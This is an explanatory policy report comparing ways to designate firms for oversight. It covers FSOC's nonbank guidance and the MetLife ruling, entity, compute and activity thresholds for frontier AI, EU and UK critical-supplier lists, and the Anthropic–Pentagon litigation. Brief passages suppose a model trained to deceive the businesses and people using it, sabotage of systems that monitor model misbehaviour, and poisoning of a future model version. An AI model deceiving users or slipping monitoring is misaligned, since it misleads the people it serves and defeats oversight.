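In 2012 FSOC looked for dangerous companies directly, starting with its numerical screen. Under its 2019 guidance, FSOC would first search whole markets for risky products and practices and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It expected to consider designating a company only in rare cases, such as when no regulator had authority over the practice that caused the danger.

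Under President Biden, FSOC dropped both this order of priority and a promise to weigh costs against benefits in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). It wanted to be free to respond to threats from any source. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) described the change as a reversal of key parts of the Trump administration's framework. On March 25, 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose restoring most of that framework.

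The name "activities-based approach" is confusing because the Dodd-Frank Act also has an activities standard, which is a ground for designating a company. Under the activities-based approach, FSOC does not designate a company if existing regulators can fix the problem.

#### What the 2026 proposal would require

The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) starts with market monitoring. When FSOC found a potential risk, it would assess what could trigger the risk, how the risk would spread, how it would affect the financial system, and whether it could significantly damage the wider economy. FSOC would then work with the relevant regulators, mostly informally. It could also write to an agency and request a written reply by a set date explaining what the agency planned to do and when. This written request is new, but it leaves the decision with the agency. FSOC's formal recommendations to regulators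 are also not binding.

FSOC would turn to a particular company only if this process failed. The company would have to pose a threat serious enough "to inflict severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". The 2023 framework requires only that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. FSOC quantifies neither threshold, but it says explicitly that the new one is higher.

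The company would also get a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary evaluation, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. For example, a lender that relied on overnight borrowing might replace it with five-year bonds. This could make the financial system safer at much less cost than designation. But the process is slow compared with a bank run, since Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. FSOC would keep its statutory power to act faster in an emergency.

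Before designating a company, FSOC would have to conclude that the expected benefits justified the expected costs. The costs would include the company's spending on compliance, any harm to its ability to innovate, and any reduction in the credit available to the public. To estimate the benefits, FSOC would assess how likely the company was to fall into financial distress, using measures such as market prices and the strength of its balance sheet. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that both the cost-benefit test and the assessment of distress follow the court ruling in MetLife's case.

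Whether designating a company is worthwhile could depend on its estimated chance of failing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's failure would cost the economy $400 billion, and that Federal Reserve supervision would cut its yearly chance of failing from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The expected benefit is 0.0025 × $400 billion, or $1 billion a year, so designation is worthwhile if it costs $800 million a year. If the chance of failure was only 0.5 percent to begin with and supervision again cut it by a quarter, the benefit would be $500 million a year, which is less than the cost. Nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

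FSOC would soften the test by assuming a weak economy and a financial industry already under stress, which raises the estimated chance of failure. It would also quantify only what it could reasonably estimate, and it would not have to find that distress was likely. Still, a company fighting a designation would have many more figures to dispute.

FSOC would also treat regulation that holds back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability. This would help such a company because opponents of a designation could argue that the designation itself made the system less stable.

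#### Whether it will take effect

The 2023 guidance appears to be still in force, as FSOC does not seem to have issued a final version of the proposal. Public comment closed on May 14, 2026. At FSOC's July 15 meeting, staff presented the comments and the members agreed to keep working on a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory* (2026), an account of the September 29 meeting, lists votes only on the budget and the previous minutes.

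The next administration can easily reverse guidance, so supporters of the higher bar also want a statute. The Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act would make FSOC consider its other tools and consult a company and its main regulator before moving to designate the company. The bill has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, and a House committee approved it by 47 votes to 4, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter of support, *FSOC Improvement Act* (2026). ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the House passed it by voice vote in February 2026. It went to the Senate Banking Committee two days later and was still there in August, according to LegiScan's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2025). The bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate acts.

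#### A committee that never met

In March 2024, the inspectors general of the financial agencies began an audit to assess, among other things, whether the 2023 guidance was adequate to address threats to financial stability. They declined to judge the guidance because it was about to change, as they explained in the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a memorandum sent to the Treasury Secretary on July 30. FSOC's member agencies had told the auditors that the process supported their work, but they had helped to write it.

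The auditors found that the nonbank designations committee of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC replied that it had not selected any company for designation and that two other committees were watching for threats. The auditors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter.

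The committee did not meet during almost four years under the 2019 guidance or about eight months under the easier 2023 guidance. FSOC has not designated a nonbank company since MetLife in December 2014. Strict guidance can explain only part of that gap, since FSOC's members also seem to have had little interest in designating any company.

### The argument over nonbanks

Supporters of the activities-based approach argue first that it treats competitors more fairly. If FSOC designates one insurer but not its rival, customers may move to the rival because its compliance costs are lower, and take the risky business with them. A rule for every firm that does that business avoids this. Existing regulators also tend to know their own markets better than FSOC does. The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf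 of investment funds, whose managers FSOC once considered designating.

In 2012 FSOC proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission tighten the rules for all money market funds, and the commission did so in 2014. Investors still ran from some of the funds in March 2020, the government had to step in, and the commission changed the rules again in 2023. Regulating the whole industry was workable because one regulator had authority over every fund, but it took years and the first set of rules was inadequate.

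Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019) that regulating firms and regulating activities complement each other, and that officials were wrong to treat them as substitutes. Some dangers come from how activities combine inside one company. In 2008 AIG lost cash through its sales of credit default swaps and its securities lending at the same time. A regulator studying either business across the whole market could have missed their combined effect on AIG. The three legal scholars also thought activities-based regulation was especially difficult in the United States, because so many agencies share authority over finance.

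FSOC concedes in the Federal Register that addressing activities first may delay action on a threat that designation would handle more effectively, and that coordinating several agencies may be less precise than dealing with one company. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that FSOC's proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

The case for having both tools is stronger than the case for either alone. But a backup power does little to deter companies if officials are reluctant to use it, and they may rarely use one that requires a two-thirds vote, a long investigation and now perhaps a cost-benefit analysis.

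### Regulating the AI developer

In AI policy, entity-based regulation means placing duties on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open what duties covered developers should have.

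Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument partly on a comparison between banks and drug companies. Regulators can approve a pill as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank stops managing its risks, so regulators have to watch the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because models change quickly and their safety depends on the company's continuing work.

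Several dangers they describe do not come from any one model. A spy could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model elsewhere. A disgruntled employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. A developer could also have a highly capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data, and the two could be far more dangerous together. Rules that apply to each model separately would fail to address these dangers, much as rules for separate activities could have failed to address the problem at AIG.

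A spending test also spares regulators from deciding whether a count of training operations should include failed training runs and the generation of artificial training data. Both cost money, so a spending total includes them automatically. But a company that makes its own chips has to put a price on them, and one that uses the same researchers for chatbots and search has to divide their salaries. A developer might also dispute what its research was for, since the sample definition covers work aimed at abilities comparable to human cognition.

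The bigger weakness is that spending is a poor measure of danger. The newcomer in the earlier worked example would probably spend far less than $1 billion, yet its model is as good at hacking as the large lab's. Ball and Ramakrishnan count the exclusion of small companies as a benefit because it protects start-ups and saves scarce regulatory staff for the largest developers. That argument made sense while, by their 2025 estimate, only five to ten American companies could build frontier models. It becomes less convincing as the cost of matching those companies falls.

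Ball also made the developer the unit of oversight in an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers would volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. An opt-in scheme needs no threshold, but a developer that would rather risk lawsuits can stay out.

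### Regulating the model

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute had generally produced more capable models, developers could estimate the total before training started, and outsiders could in principle check it against records of chip use. Heim and Koessler recommended compute as a first filter to identify models that deserved a closer look, but did not think it should determine a developer's obligations for a model.

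Their case dates from a time when most gains came from bigger training runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, and it did better with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

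A threshold based on training compute does not account for how much computation a model uses when it runs. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with 80 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to give a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute is the same. Training compute also stays the same when a developer runs hundreds of copies of a small model as a team.

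Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and ability. But teaching a model to reason takes compute too, which California's current law counts, and the strongest developers still train very large models. Compute is therefore still useful for finding the biggest projects early, which is close to how Heim and Koessler wanted to use it, but it is much less useful for showing that a model below the threshold is safe.

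A regulator could test for dangerous abilities directly, as the National Security Agency does. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. This problem is serious when developers test their own models and less so when the government tests them, though officials then need early access to every model that might qualify.

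#### The California report's four kinds of threshold

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorted possible thresholds into four kinds:

- Properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- The cost of making the model, such as the compute used to train it
- Properties of the model, such as its results on tests of dangerous abilities
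- The model's impact, such as how many people or businesses use it

The experts were sceptical of general measures of company size, because a small AI company can build a powerful model and a large company may do little AI work of its own. They thought compute was the most attractive cost measure then available, but that regulators should combine it with others for most purposes. They thought test results and observed impact were promising but hard to use in practice. The right threshold depended on the rule's purpose.

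Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test falls between two of these kinds because it applies to the developer but measures its spending on AI work. It therefore avoids the objection to counting employees. A supermarket chain with 300,000 staff would not be covered unless it spent heavily on building general-purpose AI.

### Regulating the use

Activities-based regulation of AI would apply to anyone who used it for a certain purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to services or jobs. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have had to write both documents before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses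 who sees the advertisement.

They also doubt that users can deal with the most worrying risks. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive people, a hospital or shop that buys access to it would struggle to notice, and may itself be deceived.

Both points are good, but HB 1709 was an unusually broad bill about discrimination, so it is weak evidence about narrow rules. A rule requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences would apply whichever model had helped the buyer, including the newcomer's model and unregistered models. Narrow rules work best where an attacker needs something from a business that regulators can find. There is no similar seller to check when someone uses a model to write malicious software at home.

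The table compares what the three approaches catch, and adds the supplier regimes discussed next.

| Case | Developer's spending | Model's training compute | Rules on use | Supplier others depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer with a dangerous model | Misses it | Misses it if training was efficient | Catch particular uses | Misses it until important customers depend on it |
| Old model still in use | Covered while its developer spends enough | Covered even after it becomes unremarkable | Covered like any other | Covered while customers depend on it |
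| Many small models in one company | Covered together | Usually measured separately, so may all escape | Covered if used for a regulated purpose | Covered if the company's services are critical |
| Criminal misuse | Only through the developer's safeguards | Only through the developer's safeguards | Direct, but criminals ignore the rules | Mostly outside its purpose |

Lawmakers can also use one unit to decide who is covered and another to decide what the duties cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a model could trigger duties covering risky activities across the whole company. California's SB 53 works roughly this way, since training one model above its compute threshold can create duties for the whole company.

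### Regulating the supplier

A supplier can be critical because many important firms would have trouble operating without it. The eight financial market utilities that the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated in 2012 are examples, but FSOC can designate such suppliers only for payment, clearing and settlement. It also cannot designate AI developers as systemically important companies, because they are not mainly financial businesses. Under a 1962 law, American bank regulators can examine companies that perform services for banks, but they do not publish a list of critical ones.

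#### The EU's list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate critical technology providers. They have to consider:

- how a large failure at the provider would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services, given how many firms use it and how large they are
- how systemically important those firms are
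- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace the provider or move data and work elsewhere

These criteria measure the harm that losing a provider would cause. They resemble the interconnectedness and substitutability categories in the Basel score, but they cover a bank's suppliers instead of the bank. The authorities apply them to a provider's corporate group as a whole.

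The evidence comes mainly from customers, because each financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. In 2025 the authorities used these registers to identify suppliers that appeared repeatedly. They notified the likely candidates, which had six weeks to object. Using customers' records avoids a problem with self-identification, since a bank has little reason to hide a supplier's importance. The regulator also does not have to predict an unprecedented chain of failures, as FSOC had to for the life insurers.

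The first list, published on November 18, 2025, named 19 providers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and several telecommunications and data centre companies. None of the 19 has AI model development as its main business. Google and Microsoft do develop AI models, but the authorities named their cloud and operating companies because financial firms buy services from them.

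A listed provider gets a lead overseer that can demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the provider withholds information, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The provider can decline to follow a recommendation, but national regulators can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of its service. Such an order would also hurt those firms, so regulators would probably hesitate to use it against the providers that are hardest to replace.

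#### Could an AI developer be listed?

DORA does not exclude AI developers, and the authorities must update the list of critical providers every year. They also have to count indirect reliance. If ten banks buy fraud detection from ten software companies, and all ten products run on the same developer's model, a failure at that developer could affect every bank on the same day. The authorities could designate the developer even if it had no contract with any bank.

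Designating an AI developer as a critical supplier is harder in practice. Many firms get access to AI models through a cloud company, so the cloud company stands out in the registers as the supplier. A bank doesn't rely on a chatbot for a critical function if it only uses it to summarise meetings, and it isn't very dependent on a developer if it can switch to another developer's model in an afternoon. If it downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, it may not be buying a continuing service from the developer at all. An AI developer is most likely to qualify once banks use its models for payments, fraud checks or lending and have built their systems around them.

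#### The UK's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime, but the Treasury makes the designations. Under a 2023 law, it can designate a supplier to financial firms if a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It must also consult the financial regulators and let the supplier respond. The regulators' rules for designated suppliers took effect in January 2025 and cover matters such as testing, incident reporting and recovery plans.

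A year later the Treasury had not designated anyone. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The British regime could cover an AI developer as easily as the EU's could, but the delay is a familiar problem. The power existed before ministers had decided whom to designate, and the rules have no effect until they do.

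#### The Financial Stability Board's warning

International regulators have become more worried about dependence on AI and its misuse. In a 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board, which cannot make binding rules, examined how financial firms rely on a few suppliers in the AI supply chain. It suggested indicators regulators could use to track criticality, concentration and substitutability. In June 2026 the board proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI, two of them about cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026).

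The Financial Stability Board went further in August 2026. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also runs the Bank of England, wrote that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across markets (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). He was especially concerned about highly concentrated suppliers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). Attackers who got into one widely used provider could disrupt many banks at once.

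Bailey asked financial firms to prepare to rebuild critical systems from nothing after an attack. He also asked governments to support the safe release of models, and warned that many countries lacked effective procedures for this, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. The European Central Bank told eurozone banks to submit plans by October 31 for dealing with threats from new models.

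DORA and the British regime can help with recovery and supplier security, but they give financial regulators no control over the release of a model by a company that financial firms do not depend on. If no bank used a new company's hacking model, the company would stay off both lists, but a criminal could still use the model to attack a cloud provider that half the banks in Europe rely on.

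## What courts require of a designation

A company can usually ask a court to overturn its designation. When an American regulator designates companies case by case, judges generally apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. They check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision, not whether the decision was the best one. MetLife still won under this lenient test in 2016. Companies that challenged EU designations based on user numbers lost in the EU's General Court, mainly because the European Commission had much less to prove.

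### MetLife against the Financial Stability Oversight Council

On July 16, 2013, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) told MetLife that it had reached the last of FSOC's three screening stages. MetLife had no notice of the first two, which FSOC carried out internally. Staff meetings and 21,000 pages of submissions followed over the next 14 months. FSOC proposed designating MetLife in September 2014, held a hearing in November and approved the designation on December 18 by nine votes to one, 17 months after the first notice.

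MetLife sued in January 2015. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington could only dismiss the lawsuit or rescind the designation. She rescinded it on March 30, 2016. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) found fault with FSOC's reasoning, and the number of meetings and pages behind the designation could not make up for it.

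#### The argument MetLife lost

MetLife argued that it fell short of the 85 percent test for a financial company because the law described insurance as a financial activity "in any State", and more than a quarter of its revenue and 30 percent of its assets were abroad.

FSOC replied that MetLife had claimed the opposite in 2000, when it wanted the legal status of a financial holding company and certified to the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business. Collyer noted that the list included insurers in Uruguay and Indonesia. She also held that assets only have to be "related to" financial activities, a broad phrase, and that MetLife was eligible for designation. An AI developer that has told investors its model matches the best in the world would have similar trouble denying it to a regulator.

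#### Vulnerability

In its 2012 guidance, FSOC reserved three of its six categories for judging how vulnerable a company was to distress. When FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six to measure the damage that MetLife's distress would do and never assessed how likely that distress was.

FSOC argued that the guidance had always meant this, since the same weaknesses that make a company fail also spread its failure to others. It added that estimating the likelihood of distress would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Collyer thought FSOC had plainly promised a vulnerability assessment in the guidance. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, and FSOC did neither because it denied having made a change.

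Collyer based this part of the ruling on FSOC's own guidance, which said it would assess vulnerability. She did not hold that the Dodd-Frank Act requires regulators to estimate a company's chance of failing. FSOC could have avoided the problem by openly revising its guidance before it designated MetLife. The ruling also gives regulators an awkward incentive to publish vague standards, which commit them to less.

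#### Exposures and losses

FSOC's guidance said a company threatened financial stability only if its distress would do "significant damage" to the broader economy. To show that MetLife met this test, FSOC added up what other firms had at stake in the company. For example, investors held $30.6 billion of one kind of MetLife security, and FSOC concluded that they "could sustain losses". It did not estimate how large the losses would be or which investors would be in trouble as a result.

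MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which is property a lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay. FSOC refused, arguing that lenders who seized the collateral would sell it, which would push down prices and hurt other firms that held similar assets.

That argument is reasonable, but it needs a calculation. Suppose a bank has lent an insurer $10 billion, with $9 billion of bonds as collateral. If the insurer defaults and the bonds keep their value, the bank loses at most $1 billion. If forced selling cuts bond prices by 10 percent, the collateral is worth $8.1 billion and the bank loses $1.9 billion, while everyone else who owns those bonds loses 10 percent of their value. FSOC in effect counted the full $10 billion and did not calculate the losses that would follow. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

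FSOC relied only on the Dodd-Frank Act's distress standard, which requires a causal link from a company's distress to damage in the wider economy. Collyer observed that FSOC's approach would have suited the Act's activities standard, under which a company's size and connections can themselves be the threat.

#### Cost

MetLife claimed that designation would cost it billions of dollars. FSOC refused to consider this, arguing that the Dodd-Frank Act explicitly required cost-benefit analysis in other provisions but not for designation. It also argued that the costs would come later, from Federal Reserve standards that did not yet exist.

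Nine months before the MetLife ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Michigan v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate power plants' emissions if doing so was "appropriate and necessary", and it had treated an estimated $9.6 billion a year in costs as irrelevant to that question. The Supreme Court held that a regulation is not appropriate if it does far more harm than good. Collyer found the same word in the Dodd-Frank Act, which tells FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. She counted cost as risk-related because having to spend billions of dollars could make MetLife more likely to fail.

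This is the most debatable of the three findings. In the emissions law, "appropriate" was the condition for regulating at all, whereas in the Dodd-Frank Act the word describes extra factors that FSOC may choose to add to a list. MetLife had also only alleged a link between compliance costs and its risk of failure, though FSOC had not answered the allegation.

#### An appeal that nobody finished

FSOC appealed, and its best argument was that Congress had told it to assess what would happen if a company got into distress, not how likely that was. Financial crises are hard to forecast, and AIG had a high credit rating until shortly before its rescue in 2008. If a regulator had to show that a company was likely to fail, it would mostly designate companies too late to help.

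The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring defended FSOC's discretion on other grounds. *Regulation by Threat* (2017) argues that the designation power works largely as a deterrent, because a company that fears designation has a reason to avoid becoming dangerous. If FSOC has to meet a precise and demanding standard of proof, the threat weakens. But a company can respond sensibly to a threat only if it has some idea what would trigger it.

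The appeals court in Washington heard the case in October 2016 but had not ruled when the Trump administration took over. In January 2018 FSOC and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did.

Collyer's decision ended MetLife's designation, but it does not bind other judges, even in the same court, and a designated company can also sue in the district where it has its head office. No appeals court has decided whether FSOC must consider cost. The ruling has still been influential, largely because regulators have chosen to follow it, as FSOC did in its 2026 proposal. FSOC's argument that Collyer should defer to its reading of an ambiguous law has become weaker since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such laws for themselves.

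### European challenges to numerical designations

The Commission can designate a very large platform under the Digital Services Act by establishing that the platform reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, without having to predict how it will affect people.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting falls under the platform rules. It reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that about 30 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of its sales. In September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission. Under the ruling, a company that wants a lower count has to keep the data to prove it. Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' listings, so the Commission could count them all.

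Amazon challenged the law rather than the count of its users. It argued that online shops do not create systemic risks and that the designation violated its rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court rejected these arguments in November 2025. It held that legislators had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that a marketplace with more than 45 million users might spread illegal products on a large scale.

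ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for "gatekeepers" between businesses and consumers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU over three years. To rebut this presumption, the company must present arguments that "manifestly call into question" its gatekeeper status. ByteDance argued that most of its value came from China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google. The General Court ruled in July 2024 that these arguments did not meet that standard, partly because TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU.

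ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Zalando and Amazon said that they would appeal as well.

Meta and TikTok won a case in September 2025, but it concerned only the supervisory fee that very large platforms pay. The fee depends on user numbers, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the decisions that set each company's fee. The General Court held that the method was so essential that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt the method in the correct form. An AI developer might try a similar argument about training compute, because the Commission explains how to count it in guidelines. That argument would be harder to win, since the Commission does not bill companies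 through guidelines.

#### Who suffers from missing evidence

Nobody knew how MetLife's policyholders would behave in a panic, so FSOC could not complete its causal chain and the court struck down the designation. A bright-line threshold with a right of rebuttal puts the burden of proof on the company instead. If nobody can tell whether a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is dangerous, the model stays in the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

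There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on AI developers, who have the model, the test results and the people who understand them. But this burden is heavier for small developers, and proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is difficult for anyone. If a tester fails to get a model to write working attack software, the tester may only have not tried hard enough.

An American legislature can also set a numerical threshold in a statute, as California did. No agency then has to make a finding about a particular developer, and a court would ask little more than whether the legislature had a rational basis for the threshold. If an agency sets the threshold, it has to defend its choice, but it can do so once for all developers.

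### A sector label does not create power

Water is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the EPA is its lead agency. In March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum telling states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during sanitary surveys, the routine inspections states carry out under drinking water law. The sector label gave the agency no authority to require this, so it had to argue that existing rules about inspecting a water system's equipment already covered the computers that run it.

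Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued over the EPA's memorandum, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created new duties without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires, and that Congress had chosen a lighter approach in 2018, when it told larger water systems to assess their own risks. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 without explaining why, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

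The court never decided whether the EPA's reading of the law was right. But the EPA, which had led a listed sector for years, could not keep a basic security check in force for eight months. If the president listed AI as a sector, its lead agency would be in a weaker position than the EPA, because there is no AI equivalent of the drinking water law to reinterpret.

### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

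Anthropic is the AI developer that has fought a designation in court, and the designation came from a customer, the Pentagon. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in early 2026 it demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

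The formal notices arrived on March 4. They relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | 2010 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Similar, but also to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
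| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

#### The California ruling

The Pentagon's entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that this was impossible. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off, and any new version must pass the Pentagon's own tests before it is installed. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version and that the government could not trust the company.

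Judge Rita Lin held that Congress had aimed the 2010 law at covert sabotage, which does not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The law also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures would not work and to explain this to Congress. In his letters, he asserted that they would not work but discussed no alternatives. The timing also looked bad, because Michael finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

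Judge Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious. The judge also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. The court set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies. The government had already appealed an earlier temporary order, and Axios expected it to appeal this ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

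#### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, read the 2018 law much more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones.

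The majority also allowed Hegseth to cut off Claude entirely without examining every possible use of it. It found no retaliation because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's views on AI regulation. It considered any error in failing to give advance notice harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused in June to reverse its decision.

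Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She inferred from the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" meant something deceptive, and argued that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon threaten any supplier that refused its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. By contrast, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company embedded in military systems should not have "a private veto over lawful operations".

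The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Pentagon has a strong case for refusing to depend on a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it could do that by ending the contract. It is harder to decide whether a disagreement about terms makes the supplier a national security risk that other contractors must also avoid in their defence work. Henderson's reading fits the rest of the definition better.

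On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court agrees to do so, the label under the 2018 law stays in force.

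#### Exclusion is not supervision

Under the supply chain label, the Pentagon and its contractors must stop using Anthropic's products in defence work. Anthropic doesn't have to test a model, report an incident or fix anything, and it can sell the same model to everyone else. A frontier AI designation would do roughly the opposite, since the developer would keep operating under closer oversight. Hegseth seems to have considered both approaches, since in February he also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

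A designation's purpose affects how closely judges review it. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military gets AI during a war. A civilian regulator that wanted to supervise a developer could not count on as much deference.

### The record an AI designation would need

Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department designate AI developers case by case, and the department wanted to designate the newcomer from the earlier examples. The newcomer's small, cheaply trained model completes 80 of 100 secret hacking tasks.

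The department would need to state a standard and follow it. If its guidance promised to assess a developer's safeguards as well as its model's abilities, a finding based on the test score alone would repeat FSOC's mistake of designating MetLife without assessing the company's vulnerability to financial distress.

The department would also need evidence of a causal path to harm. A score of 80, like the $30.6 billion of MetLife securities, measures what could go wrong but not what would. The department would have to explain who could get access to the model, how often its safeguards fail, which real systems have the flaws it can exploit, and how much more damage an attacker could do with it than with a model already available. It need not produce an exact probability. Collyer faulted FSOC for making no estimate of losses at all, and a range with stated assumptions would be much better than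 saying only that harm could occur.

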